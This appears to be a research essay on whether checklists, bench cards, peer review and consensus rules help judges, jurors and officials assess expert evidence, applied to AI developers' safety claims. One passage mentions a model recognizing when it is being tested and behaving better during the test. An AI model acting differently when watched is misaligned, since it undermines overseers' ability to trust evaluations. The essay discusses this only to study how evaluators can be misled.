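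One of Dawes's cases suggests a way around the coding problem. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted new bullets, and each side of the dispute brought ballistics experts to argue for or against particular ones. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked policymakers what a bullet should do. They said it should stop an attacker, cause little serious injury and spare bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on those points, which the researchers weighted equally, and the city council accepted the resulting choice. Officials could treat an AI safety claim in the same way, by choosing the criteria themselves and having independent evaluators supply the ratings, although this differs from a checklist that a judge fills in alone.

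### Questions the user cannot answer

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, described the difficulty as the "novice/2-expert problem". Two apparent experts disagree, and a novice who cannot rely on their own opinion of the subject has to decide which one to trust. A judge is in this position when a company's scientist and a plaintiff's scientist disagree about a safety test.

Goldman divides experts' statements into exoteric ones, which a novice may be able to check, and esoteric ones, which belong to the field and which a novice cannot check from personal knowledge. "The company tested the version it released" is close to exoteric, because a novice can compare two version numbers, while "Two more weeks of testing would not have changed the result" is esoteric. A novice also has difficulty judging how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, and so could answer every checklist item about the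 evidence correctly and still not know whether the evidence is enough.

In 1998 the legal scholar Scott Brewer argued that judges and jurors without scientific training generally have no sound basis for choosing between qualified scientists who disagree, so their choice is arbitrary even when it happens to be right. He thought parties were owed a decision that wasn't arbitrary, and called this "intellectual due process". If he is right, the remedy is a decision-maker with scientific training, and a bench card would only make an arbitrary choice look orderly. Beecher-Monas (2000), in *Intellectual Due Process*, was more hopeful and offered judges working rules for assessing scientific testimony. Experiments can address part of their disagreement by testing whether judges with such rules distinguish good science from bad.

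### Judging the source

Novices may not need to follow the argument. Goldman lists other evidence they could use: whether other experts agree, what credentials the experts have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. If one expert in a debate rebuts every point and the other never answers, that is also some evidence that the first knows more, even if the novice can't assess the rebuttals. A checklist item of this kind would be "Has the company replied to its critics' specific objections?" Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are weak evidence of knowledge, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. Brewer made a similar point about demeanor, which is least trustworthy where people pay well for it.

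In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson (2011) turned this approach into criteria for the public. Lay people judge whether speakers have relevant expertise, whether they are honest and responsible, and whether the trustworthy experts agree. She applied the criteria to global warming and concluded that anyone with an ordinary education and web access could easily do the same. Her demonstration shows that the information is available, but it did not test the criteria on lay users. Anderson herself notes that surveys found a gap between the scientific consensus and public opinion.

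Global warming is also a favorable case, because thousands of scientists have studied the same public evidence for decades. A claim that one new model passed its safety tests may rest on records that only the developer and a few outsiders have seen, and no consensus can form in the time a court or agency has. The people who know most about the tests often work for the company, so they do well on the criterion of expertise but poorly on honesty. Anderson's approach should work better on general questions that many researchers have published on, such as whether a type of test is known to miss things.

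A developer's past record is also hard to use, because safety claims seldom resolve cleanly. Goldman notes that a novice may later be able to check a statement they can't assess today, as when an astronomer predicts an eclipse and anyone can look up on the day. An official could still keep a record of a developer's checkable statements, such as release dates, promised reports and corrections to earlier results, but a company that delivers its reports on time might still be wrong about risk.

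### Five answers that share one gap

Agreement deserves less weight when the sources are not independent. Goldman's examples are a guru whose followers repeat whatever the guru believes, and a rumor that a listener hears from four people who all accepted it uncritically. Agreement among the answers on a checklist also deserves less weight when they all come from one reader.

Suppose a checklist has five items, and a reader's answer to each points the right way 60% of the time, whether the claim is sound or flawed. Half of all claims are sound, so the reader starts at even odds. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five answers are right is

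10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68

A reader who follows the majority is therefore right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single item. When all five answers agree, the probability that they are right is 88%, because each answer multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and 1.5⁵ gives odds of about 7.6 to 1.

All five answers could also depend on the same piece of missing knowledge. For instance, the reader may not know that a model can sometimes recognize a test and behave better during it. That gap could affect the answers about coverage, realism, test length, outside review and the final conclusion. In the extreme case, the five answers are all right in 60% of claims and all wrong in the other 40%. Accuracy stays at 60%, but the reader sees five matching answers every time and, treating them as independent, may feel 88% sure. This worsens the reader's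 Brier score from 0.24 to 0.32, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%.

Partial overlap causes much of the same harm. If the shared gap decides all five answers for half of the claims and the errors are independent for the rest, the majority is right 64% of the time. Five matching answers are then right only 62% of the time, compared with 88% if all errors were independent. Frequent agreement can itself be a warning, because with independent errors at this rate, all five answers would match for only 9% of claims. A reader whose answers nearly always match either has very good items or is in effect answering the same question five times.

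Coady replies to Goldman in *When experts disagree* that agreement between sources that aren't independent can still add information, and that Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption. The extreme case above doesn't depend on Goldman's general principle. By stipulation, once the reader has answered one item, the other four answers would be the same whether the claim was sound or flawed, so they can't add information.

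Adding items can also lower accuracy even when the items don't overlap. If three independent items are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time. If the designer adds two technical items on which the reader can only guess, and all five count equally, accuracy falls to 61%. Dawes's equal weights work because every item in the sum is informative.

### More information and more confidence

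In an experiment that Stuart Oskamp published in 1965, 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists, read a patient's case history in four installments. After each installment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the patient and stated their confidence. Accuracy was 26% after the first installment and 28% after the last; guessing would have scored 20%. Average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

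In a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, Paul Slovic reported a similar pattern among experts at predicting horse races. From a list of 88 variables about a horse's past performance, eight handicappers chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 they would most want, then predicted races with each amount of information. Collins reports in *Additional information* that they picked the winner in 17% of races with either 5 or 40 variables, compared with 10% expected by chance. Their confidence rose from a realistic 19% with 5 variables to above 30% with 40.

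Average accuracy stayed flat, but individual results varied. In the part of the talk reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020), Slovic says that more information made three of the eight handicappers less accurate and two more accurate, while three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident. The handicappers also judged races a second time, and their two rankings differed more when they had more information. More information therefore worsened the inconsistency that gives Dawes's formulas their advantage.

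The third well-known study is Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*. In one experiment, college football experts predicted games from statistics without knowing the teams' names. They started with 6 performance measures for each team and received 6 more at a time until they had 30. Accuracy rose from 63% to 67% and confidence from 68% to 79%, so the gap between them grew from 5 points to 12. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people do not allow for their limited ability to use the extra information. The psychologist Art Markman, who describes the experiment in *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011), adds that more evidence gives people more freedom to pick the parts that fit what they already believe.

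In all three studies, the same people answered repeatedly, so some may have raised their confidence only because that seemed the natural response to new material. Hall, Ariss and Todorov avoided this problem in *The illusion of knowledge* by comparing two groups. Both groups predicted professional basketball games from each team's record and the halftime score, but only one also saw the teams' names. Seeing the names made people more confident and less accurate. A checklist item about who reviewed a safety report could have the same effect if a famous name distracts people from what the reviewer found.

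### What these experiments leave open

The participants in these studies received facts, whereas a checklist mostly supplies questions, which can expose gaps in what someone knows. A handicapper given 40 variables has a number for each one, but an official who tries to answer "What did the tests leave out?" may have no answer and become less sure. Some diagnostic checklists in medicine have improved doctors' calibration.

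More information does not always raise confidence faster than accuracy. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2016) found that confidence and accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament rose at about the same rate as news came in, with only slight overconfidence. However, tournament forecasters learn how events turned out, which judges of safety claims usually do not. Background knowledge can also matter more than the amount of material. In *The more the better*, Dickert had 90 people judge whether the perpetrators in eight real German cases had acted with premeditation, and compared their answers with the rulings of the Federal Court of Justice. People with legal training were more accurate and more confident, whether they received much information or little.

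A procedure that should prompt doubt can instead increase confidence. Hu and Simmons (2019), in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence*, tested an exercise in which people assign a probability to each possible outcome instead of only naming the likeliest. Earlier research had found that the exercise reduced overconfidence, and Hu and Simmons expected the same. In ten studies, in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences, it usually increased overconfidence, apparently by reinforcing what people already believed. The exercise resembles a checklist more than racing statistics do, because it gave participants a procedure and no new facts. A checklist that leads a reader through the reasons for a first impression could also increase overconfidence.

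### Predictions for the later evidence

If Goldman is right about esoteric statements, checklists should improve sensitivity mainly through items that a reader can settle from the document or everyday knowledge, such as whether a study had a comparison group or whether the claim is broader than the test. Items that require expertise, such as "Was the method adequate?", should barely change sensitivity and affect only skepticism or confidence. If researchers plant both kinds of flaw in an experiment, checklists should improve detection of the flaws readers can check themselves, with little improvement on those that require expertise.

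Checklists should most help people who know enough to answer the items but would not reliably think of them or combine them well. Complete novices should gain less, except on the simplest items, and specialists who already ask the questions should gain little beyond consistency. A scoring rule should help most when the raters can judge each item correctly, as in Denver. Teaching people how to answer an item should therefore help more than giving them the item alone.

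How much a checklist helps should also depend on the claim. It should help most when the flaw is visible in the report and least when the flaw lies in something the report omits. It should become less useful once the people making the claims know what is on it and can supply the expected signs of quality, a problem Scriven warned about with indicators.

The information experiments suggest that longer checklists will make users more confident even where accuracy does not change. Items that require reasons against the claim, or that leave visible blanks when unanswered, might instead make users less confident.

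## Studies of judges and their bench books

U.S. federal judges have had a checklist for scientific evidence since 1993. It comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a lawsuit over Bendectin, a drug that women took for nausea in early pregnancy. As *A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* recounts, the suit was on behalf of two children with serious birth defects, and an obstetrician was prepared to testify that Bendectin causes such defects. The trial court ruled for the manufacturer because scientists did not generally accept his view, which was the usual test at the time. The Supreme Court then gave federal judges a broader job. They were to act as gatekeepers who decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear, and the Court suggested four factors for them to consider:

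- whether anyone can test the theory behind the evidence, and has done so;
- how often the method gives a wrong answer;
- whether the work has gone through peer review and publication;
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

The list is open-ended and unweighted, so it is closer to a bench card than a scoring scheme. A judge can find out whether a journal published a study without understanding it, but testability and error rates are harder to assess. When the case returned to the appeals court, its judges described themselves in 1995 as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses". The law professor Daniel Faigman quotes this line to support his own proposal for helping judges.

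### Stricter judges

Judges seem to have become stricter after *Daubert*. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* describes a 2001 study in which Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill searched a database of reported court opinions. The likelihood that an expert's reliability became an issue rose from 68–71% in the four years before the decision to 76–89% in the four years after it. Judges also became more likely to find the expert unreliable. Dixon and Gill concluded that standards had tightened, which encouraged litigants to challenge more of their opponents' experts.

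Those figures don't show whether the experts who lost challenges deserved to. Judges may have learned to recognize bad science or only changed their cut-off. Reported opinions also cover only a selection of cases, and the mix of challenges changed along with the standard.

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about the Daubert factors. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers. Only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the requirement that some possible observation could prove a scientific theory wrong, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. Few of the others asked the interviewer for a definition, which suggests that many did not realize they had misunderstood. The judges gave the most weight to general acceptance, which someone can apply without knowing much science.

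However, a "clear understanding" is a demanding standard. A judge who cannot explain falsifiability in a telephone interview might still notice that an expert's claim is untestable. An experiment with planted flaws is a better test of whether judges notice such problems.

### Sound and flawed versions of one study

*The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, the experiment by Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff, used that design. Kovera describes what the judges read in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. A woman was suing over sexual harassment at work, and a social psychologist planned to testify for her about a study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behavior toward women. Some judges read about a sound version of the study, and others about a version with one of three flaws.

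One flawed version had no control group, so nobody could tell how the men would have behaved without the material. Another had a confound, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result, such as a different woman interviewing each group. The last allowed for experimenter bias, which can arise when the people running a study know what result to expect. The researchers also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the work.

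The table gives the share of judges who would have admitted the testimony. The last column gives d', the measure of sensitivity, calculated from those shares.

| Version of the study | Judges who would admit it | d' against the sound version |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 17% | |
| No control group | 11% | 0.27 |
| Confound | 17% | 0 |
| Possible experimenter bias | 24% | −0.25 |

None of the differences between versions was statistically reliable. The judges rejected about five in six of the sound studies, but their skepticism did not help them distinguish good evidence from bad.

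Peer review made no difference to the judges' decisions either, although it is one of the four factors and the easiest to check. This is a little surprising because judges in the Gatowski survey relied on the opinion of the scientific community. Judges may treat general acceptance as stronger evidence than a single publication, which would be reasonable, or their survey answers may not reflect how they decide cases.

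Judges who thought the study more valid were more willing to admit it, as were those with more faith in jurors, cross-examination and opposing experts. So the judges went wrong when they assessed the study's validity, before they decided whether to admit it. Dawes described the reverse in the Hodgkin's disease case, where doctors coded the biopsies well but combined the codes badly. A better rule for combining answers would have helped these judges little, because their answers were wrong.

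A more specific list might have helped the judges. The *Daubert* factors don't include the use of a control group, though a reader can answer a question like "Was there a comparison group?" from the description. The experiment can't show how much such an item would help, because the researchers did not give a list to only some of the judges.

A later experiment came closer to the *Daubert* list by testing reliability, which is closely related to the error rate. Kovera reports that she and a colleague, Chorn, varied whether a psychologist had measured a student's intelligence with a reliable test, meaning one that gives consistent results. Judges were again willing to allow the testimony whether or not the test was reliable, so they had apparently not learned to apply the factor even though it had been on the list for a quarter of a century.

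In both experiments, the materials contained the information a judge needed. A safety report on an AI model may not mention a missing test, so judges would probably find its flaws at least as hard to see. However, a real judge has more than a short description, including briefs from both sides and sometimes a hearing with witnesses.

### Lawyers and training

Those briefs will help only if the lawyers notice the flaws. Kovera, Russano and McAuliff gave lawyers the same materials in 2002, and 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, regardless of the study's quality. When planning cross-examination, they seldom mentioned problems with the research design, and they questioned the sound study as often as the flawed ones. A judge who relied on such lawyers to answer the questions on a bench card would hear objections to sound studies as well as flawed ones.

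In Kovera and McAuliff's experiment, judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did, and rated the confounded study lower. This is evidence that trained judges were more sensitive to quality, since general suspicion would have lowered both ratings. But training made no difference to how judges rated the studies with a missing control group or possible experimenter bias. Most people would consider a missing control group easier to spot than a confound, so this pattern is odd and makes the result harder to generalize.

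The judges had also received their training before the experiment. Those who had chosen to study science may have been more interested in it, or better at it, than the rest. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), a national survey from CSAFE, a research center on forensic statistics, has the same limitation. Judges with more extensive training in forensic science were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers and reported excluding a larger share of the evidence. A self-reported exclusion rate can't establish whether they excluded the right evidence.

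None of the judges in the survey reported more than one week of training specific to forensic evidence. On average, they underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, though much less than lay people and lawyers did. They also had some sense of which evidence was reliable, ranking DNA highest and bitemarks and shoeprints lowest.

Judges may have learned such rankings from reputation, though. *What Do the Gatekeepers See?*, a study based on interviews with 41 state judges, found that the general reputation of a type of forensic evidence strongly influenced them. Reputation is a useful guide to DNA tests, which courts have dealt with for decades. AI developers' tests are much newer and change with each generation of models, so judges have little besides the company's reputation to rely on.

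Judges also tend to be confident that they can evaluate expert evidence. In a survey that Shuman, Whitaker and Champagne published in 1994, nearly 80% of judges in three states said that expert testimony was rarely too technical for them to understand. The judges in Kovera and McAuliff's experiment thought they could evaluate scientific evidence better than jurors could. Judges this confident may see little reason to consult a bench card, or to call a neutral expert when the card advises it.

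### A bench card in family court

The National Council of Juvenile and Family Court Judges (NCJFCJ) has tested one of its bench cards in real courtrooms. The card is for the first hearing in a child protection case, when a judge decides where the child will live for the time being. Some of its questions are for the judge to consider privately, such as how the court's past contact with the family has influenced the judge's thinking. Others are for the judge to ask people in the courtroom, such as "What is preventing the child from returning home TODAY?"

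NCJFCJ's *Right from the Start* (2011) reported the first results. Researchers randomly assigned judges in Los Angeles, Omaha and Portland to work with or without the card, after training both groups on racial bias. Observers then recorded which of the topics in NCJFCJ's guidelines came up at hearings. Judges with the card covered 90% of the topics, compared with 32% for judges without it. The difference was statistically significant, though the comparison included only 29 observations. In a separate comparison, the same judges covered 37% before they had the card and 76% afterwards. The card made little difference in Omaha, where judges without it already covered more topics than their colleagues elsewhere.

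The card was therefore a good reminder, but it is much less clear whether it led to better decisions. PR Newswire's press release *Study Finds New Guidelines Help Judges Better Serve Abused and Neglected Children* announced that 45% more children were able to return to their parents or live with relatives when judges used the card. NCJFCJ wanted more of these placements, but some homes are unsafe, so an increase doesn't by itself show that more placements were correct. The report's main placement findings also came from comparing the same judges before and after they received the card, so anything else that changed in those months could have contributed.

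Gonzalez and Summers (2014), in *Assessing the Long-Term Effects of Courts Catalyzing Change Preliminary Protective Hearing Benchcard*, followed 405 of the cases in Los Angeles and Portland, most of them until they closed. Their data include the judges who worked without the card.

| Outcome | Cases before the study | Judges without the card | Judges with the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| In foster care with non-relatives after first hearing | 63% | 45% | 46% |
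| With a parent after first hearing | 20% | 32% | 42% |
| With a parent after six-month review | 33% | 38% | 39% |
| New abuse or neglect petition after the case closed | | 5% | 16% |

Foster care with non-relatives fell just as much among judges who never had the card. The bias training may have caused the drop, or child welfare agencies may have changed their practice. The card may also have affected both groups, because once some judges began asking its questions, social workers and lawyers prepared the answers for every courtroom.

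If courts adopt bench cards for AI evidence, the lawyers for AI companies will prepare for the questions on them in the same way. Preparation may help in family court, because a social worker who expects a question about relatives has a reason to look for them. A company that expects a question about test coverage might run more tests, or it might only describe its existing tests better.

The last row of the table is the closest measure of accuracy in either study, because a new petition suggests that a child may not have been safe. It is also the least favorable result for the card. The question about returning home today could plausibly explain this result. Judges with the card sent children home at the first hearing in 21 of 89 cases, compared with 12 of 80 for the other judges, and children who went home then were more likely to have a new petition later (20%, compared with 7% of the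 rest). The card may have made judges more willing to send children home without making them any better at telling which homes were safe.

However, the 16% and 5% represent only ten cases and three. Gonzalez and Summers found the difference significant in a regression, but in an exact test on the raw counts, a gap this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if every case were independent, and cases before the same judge are not. Gonzalez and Summers also mention an unpublished NCJFCJ study that points in the opposite direction, in which fuller discussion at the first hearing was associated with fewer returns to foster care. They call the card's long-term effects "unsupported or potentially harmful" but still class it as promising because of the early results. According to NCJFCJ's *Process Evaluation*, the organization has introduced the card in courts across the country.

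The finding that transfers best to AI claims is that a card can greatly increase the number of questions a judge asks. In family court, the people in the room could answer most of those questions, and the judges had long been weighing such answers. Neither would be true if the question were whether a safety test measures what its designers intended.

### Peer review for the court

*Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* (Faigman, 2025) proposes that independent scientists assess the science for judges by reviewing expert witnesses' reports, much as they review papers for journals. Faigman thinks training is very unlikely to solve the problem of judges' innumeracy, given who becomes a judge. Only 6.6% of U.S. law school applicants in 2023 had majored in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Courts can already appoint neutral experts, but judges rarely want to, because they are attached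 to a system in which each side presents its own case. Faigman believes peer review would interfere less with that system.

Faigman and Amit Lakhani founded a company called JuriLytics, which sold reviews of expert reports to lawyers and judges. In a Mississippi case about auditing, the trial court appointed the company as its technical adviser. It supplied two independent reviews of each side's reports on auditing standards and two more on causation and damages, and the state's supreme court later wrote approvingly of the service. The company closed in 2020. Faigman recalls that many lawyers wanted reviews that supported their position, not an honest account of the science. Several judges told him they were reluctant to hire a for-profit company but would probably welcome the same service from a nonprofit.

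The lawyers' reaction is a reason to have the court commission the reviews, so that neither side can seek out a favorable one. A harder objection is that scientists miss flaws too. *Scientists' Evaluations of Research* reports an experiment in which medical school faculty and research psychologists read short descriptions of flawed studies. Each study had two versions, identical except that one was about something important, such as heart disease, and the other about something minor, such as heartburn. The scientists were significantly more likely to overlook the flaws when the topic was important, and more willing to recommend publication. Claims about whether an AI system is safe are clearly important.

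Reviewers may also disagree, which would again leave the judge as a novice choosing between experts, though these experts would not work for the parties. In a dispute over AI testing, the court would also have to find qualified reviewers who don't depend on the company for work and give them access to its records. Even so, a specialist could notice that the tests left out an important danger, which a judge with a bench card probably would not. The 2000 experiment, in which judges ignored publication, is weak evidence against the idea because the judges learned only that a journal had accepted the study, while Faigman's reviewers would explain its flaws.

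### Looking for consensus

The law professor Edward Cheng has proposed a Consensus Rule, under which courts would no longer decide scientific questions themselves but would have to treat whatever the relevant scientific community believes as established. Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, agree that judges and jurors are not competent to weigh the science, but they think Cheng asks too much of jurors. Under his rule, lawyers would argue about how much scientists agree instead of about the science, and jurors would still have to decide whom to believe.

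They want the judge to decide before trial whether the field has a consensus. At a hearing, people who know the field would testify about what its members think and how widely they agree. These witnesses could be scientists in the field or social scientists who study how consensus forms. If the judge finds a consensus, the jury would have to follow it. If not, the judge would go back to the *Daubert* factors.

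Caudill and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between scientific and social judgment. Deciding whether a drug causes birth defects requires specialist knowledge that differs from field to field. They think deciding whether experts agree is more like the judgments about people that everyone makes in daily life. They expect judges to improve at it with practice, because the same kind of question comes up in every field, while a juror encounters it once.

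Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer, objects that under a consensus rule the parties would litigate endlessly over which community counts. For a claim that a drug causes heart attacks, it could be cardiologists or epidemiologists. He also asks what happens when a consensus rests on a clinical trial with suspect data, since whether the trial was correct would no longer be at issue. Caudill and colleagues reply that arguing about the community is no more endless than arguing about the science, and that a party must be free to challenge a claimed consensus, including for resting on suspect data.

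That reply answers the complaint about bad data, but it brings back the task the proposal was supposed to remove, because a judge who has to decide whether suspect data undermine a consensus is weighing the science again. How often this would happen is an empirical question, and Caudill and colleagues join Cheng in calling for studies of how judges and witnesses would perform under such a rule.

The choice of community would be particularly contentious for AI, because machine learning researchers, safety engineers and security specialists may hold different standards for an adequate test. Like Anderson's criteria for lay people, a consensus hearing would suit general questions about a type of test better than a dispute over one company's new model. In such a dispute, the judge would usually have to return to the four factors.

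## Experiments with jurors

If a judge admits an expert's testimony, the jurors still have to decide how much of it to believe. Jurors are easier to study than judges, because researchers can show the same trial to many juries and give a checklist to only some of them. Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004) did this in *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, with 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Wilmington, Delaware, but were not needed that day.

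### The trial and the checklist

The jurors sat in 60 juries of eight and watched a 70-minute video of a bank robbery trial. The robber had worn a mask, and police had found a blue hooded sweatshirt near the bank with two hairs in the hood. The researchers kept most of the other evidence ambiguous so that jurors would have to consider the DNA evidence from the hairs.

The hairs matched the defendant's mitochondrial DNA, which lies outside the cell's nucleus and passes only from mother to child. Everyone in the same maternal line shares it, so a match can't single out one person. An FBI analyst testified that the match excluded 99.98% of white men, which left about 6 of the 29,000 in the area. A geneticist for the defense accepted the match but said the FBI had not properly allowed for heteroplasmy, in which one person's cells carry slightly different versions of this DNA. A man whose sample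 differed slightly from the hairs might still be their source. She excluded only 99.8%, which left 57 men.

Some of the juries received a checklist a page and a half long. The National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) reproduces it. In shortened form, its questions were:

1. Was the sweatshirt probably the one the robber wore?
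2. Did the FBI correctly identify the DNA sequences in both sets of hairs?
3. Did the FBI correctly conclude that they matched?
4. Did the FBI correctly calculate how common the sequence is? If not, did the defense expert?
5. What percentage of the white population does the match exclude?
6. How many local men could have left the hairs: 6, 57 or some other number?
7. How likely is it that the defendant was the source?

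In this decision tree, a juror who answered "no" to any of the first three questions, or to both parts of the fourth, learned that the DNA testimony would not help identify the robber.

The list puts the issues in a sensible order, but jurors had to answer the hard questions themselves. They could judge the first question from ordinary evidence, and the experts agreed about the match. The fourth question restates the experts' whole disagreement, and it is esoteric in Goldman's sense. The list also doesn't explain how to get from the sixth question to the seventh. If 57 men could have left the hairs and nothing else pointed to any of them, the chance that the defendant was the source would be 1 in 57. Other evidence, such as the scar on his cheek and his sudden supply of cash, should raise that figure, but jurors had to decide by how much.

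### What the checklist changed

The researchers randomly assigned ten juries to each of six conditions. Some juries could take notes, send written questions to a DNA expert, or use a notebook containing the experts' slides and a glossary. Before and after deliberating, every juror answered eight questions about mitochondrial DNA, most of them true-or-false. The table gives the average number of correct answers.

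| Aids the juries could use | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 5.77 |
| Notes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| Notes and questions to experts | 5.51 | 5.73 |
| Notes and checklist | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| Notes and notebook | 5.88 | 6.00 |
| All four | 5.60 | 6.14 |

Before deliberation, none of the aids made a significant difference. Afterward, the juries with the checklist and notes scored 0.13 higher than the juries with no aids, which was not significant either. Dann and colleagues put the effect size for all the aids in this comparison at 0.024, which they call very small.

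The checklist did better against the juries that could only take notes. Juries with the checklist scored 0.46 higher, a gap that would occur by chance less than 3% of the time if the checklist had no effect. In principle this is the fairest test, since the two groups differed only in the checklist. But the notes-only group had the lowest score of the six and was the only one whose score fell during deliberation. Dann and colleagues argue that a drop in that group can't explain the result, because its score did not differ significantly from that of the group with no aids. That doesn't follow, because the gap between those two groups is 0.33, most of the 0.46. Unless taking notes harms comprehension, much of the checklist's advantage here is probably due to chance.

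With 80 jurors in each group, the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 0.25 questions, even if jurors on the same jury did not influence each other. Both results are therefore compatible with a real gain of about a third of a question out of eight, or with almost no gain.

The researchers also compared all 20 juries that had the checklist with the 40 that did not. Juries with the checklist averaged 0.29 higher, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.061). The National Institute of Justice reports that jurors with the checklist did better on an expanded scale, which added two questions about probability. The notebook may account for part of the difference, because it also seemed to help, and half of the juries with the checklist had it, compared with a quarter of the others. It is also not certain which juries had the checklist, because one of the full report's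 two descriptions of the notebook includes the checklist.

Jurors who said they had used the checklist scored significantly higher than those who had not (p = 0.029), even after the researchers adjusted for education. The National Institute of Justice describes the non-users as jurors who had the checklist and declined to use it, but in the full report this group also includes everyone who never received one.

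The comparison between jurors who used the checklist and those who didn't is the weakest, because jurors chose for themselves whether to use it. Those who did may have been the ones who were paying attention. Education and scientific background did not predict who used it, but neither measures diligence. Another result from the same experiment shows how misleading self-selected groups can be. A highly publicized California case included a hearing on mitochondrial DNA while the experiment was running. Jurors who had watched many news stories about the case got 6.0 of the eight questions right before deliberating, and those who had watched none got 4.9. That gap is bigger than any between the six conditions, yet only one in five jurors remembered that the case involved DNA. The news stories can't have taught most of them much about mitochondrial DNA. Perhaps people who follow the news closely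 also listen closely to experts.

### How jurors used the checklist

About 85% of the jurors who received the checklist said they had reviewed it. In the recorded deliberations, jurors referred to its questions only eight times, in seven of the 20 juries. Two juries tried to work through it together, and both gave up about halfway. The judge in the video had told jurors to use the list as they saw fit, so the experiment tested the effect of handing out a checklist. Requiring juries to answer every question might improve their judgment, or it might only lengthen deliberations.

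Jurors liked the checklist much more than its effect on their test scores justified. Of those who had it, 69% called it at least somewhat helpful, and 56% of those who gave a reason said it had helped them understand the evidence. Jurors also liked the aids that had no measurable benefit. Of those who could take notes, 85% found them helpful, and three-quarters of those who asked a question said it mainly helped them understand the evidence. A court that chose its aids by asking jurors would probably choose notes first, even though the juries that had only notes did worst on the test.

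The checklist doesn't seem to have made jurors overconfident, since those who used it were about as confident in their preliminary verdicts as those who did not. It doesn't seem to have made them more suspicious either. The split between guilty and not guilty before deliberation was about the same in all six conditions, and so were jurors' ratings of the two experts. However, Dann and colleagues did not compare each juror's confidence with their accuracy, so they did not measure calibration.

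The experiment also has no direct measure of sensitivity, because every jury heard the same testimony. The test measured how much of that testimony jurors had absorbed, with questions such as whether mitochondria are inside the nucleus and whether a match involves comparing about 600 base pairs. None of the checklist's questions is about such facts, and a juror's test score need not reflect how well they judged the evidence. *Science in the jury box*, a journal article by Hans, Kaye and colleagues on the same experiment, describes the jurors' comprehension as moderately good but notes errors of inference.

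One of those errors is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a matching person is innocent. If 57 men match and there is no other evidence, the defendant is 98% likely to be innocent, even though the match excludes 99.8% of men. Before deliberation, 43% of jurors rejected the statement that the DNA left about a 1% chance that someone else had committed the crime. After deliberation, 32% did. Some of the jurors who didn't reject it may have reached 1% legitimately, by combining the DNA with the rest of the evidence. Deliberation therefore improved jurors' grasp of the basic facts but apparently not their grasp of what the match meant, which the checklist doesn't help them work out.

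### What jurors miss without help

Jurors may need less help thinking of questions than answering them. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes a study of 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. Jurors in those trials asked experts 257 questions, of which only 5.8% were about credentials or experience. A third were about causation, and others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions.

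McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, tested whether jurors can spot the three flaws that Kovera and McAuliff had planted in their experiment with judges. They gave 223 people eligible for jury service a simulated child sexual abuse case in which a defense expert described his own study of witnesses' memory and suggestibility. Depending on the version, the study was sound, lacked a control group, contained a confound, or left room for experimenter bias. The jurors rated the sound study higher than the one with no control group, but no higher than the other two.

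Hans cites a national survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group. A confound is harder to notice because the reader has to think of an alternative explanation that the expert hasn't mentioned. This fits the prediction that non-experts will mainly catch flaws they can check for themselves. A checklist item about confounds might therefore help very few people unless it came with an explanation.

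Even when jurors noticed the missing control group, they did not change their view of the child's credibility or of the police interview. When the study had no control group, jurors gave higher ratings of the defendant's guilt if it was published than if it was unpublished, which is hard to explain because the expert was testifying for the defense.

The courtroom may make jurors less careful. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* quotes a research summary that found mock jurors were less critical of scientific evidence in a trial than outside one, perhaps because "jurors assumed evidence admitted at trial is valid". If so, jurors rely on judges to exclude bad science, and the experiments with judges suggest that judges often fail to exclude it.

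*How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies of newer signs of research quality. Each had about 90 participants, who were laypeople in two studies and people with doctorates in the other two. They read invented legal cases, each with a research summary that pointed toward the suspect's innocence. The research had either about 10 participants or about 1,000. In some versions, its researchers had preregistered it, meaning that they had recorded their plan in advance. In others, it was a first study, a repetition of an earlier study, or a meta-analysis that combined several studies.

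Laypeople and people with doctorates both trusted larger samples more, and preregistration made no difference to either group. Only the people with doctorates trusted replications and meta-analyses more than first studies. So laypeople responded to the only numerical cue and ignored those that require some knowledge of how research goes wrong. This could mislead them about AI tests, because a developer can easily report results on thousands of questions that all measure the wrong thing.

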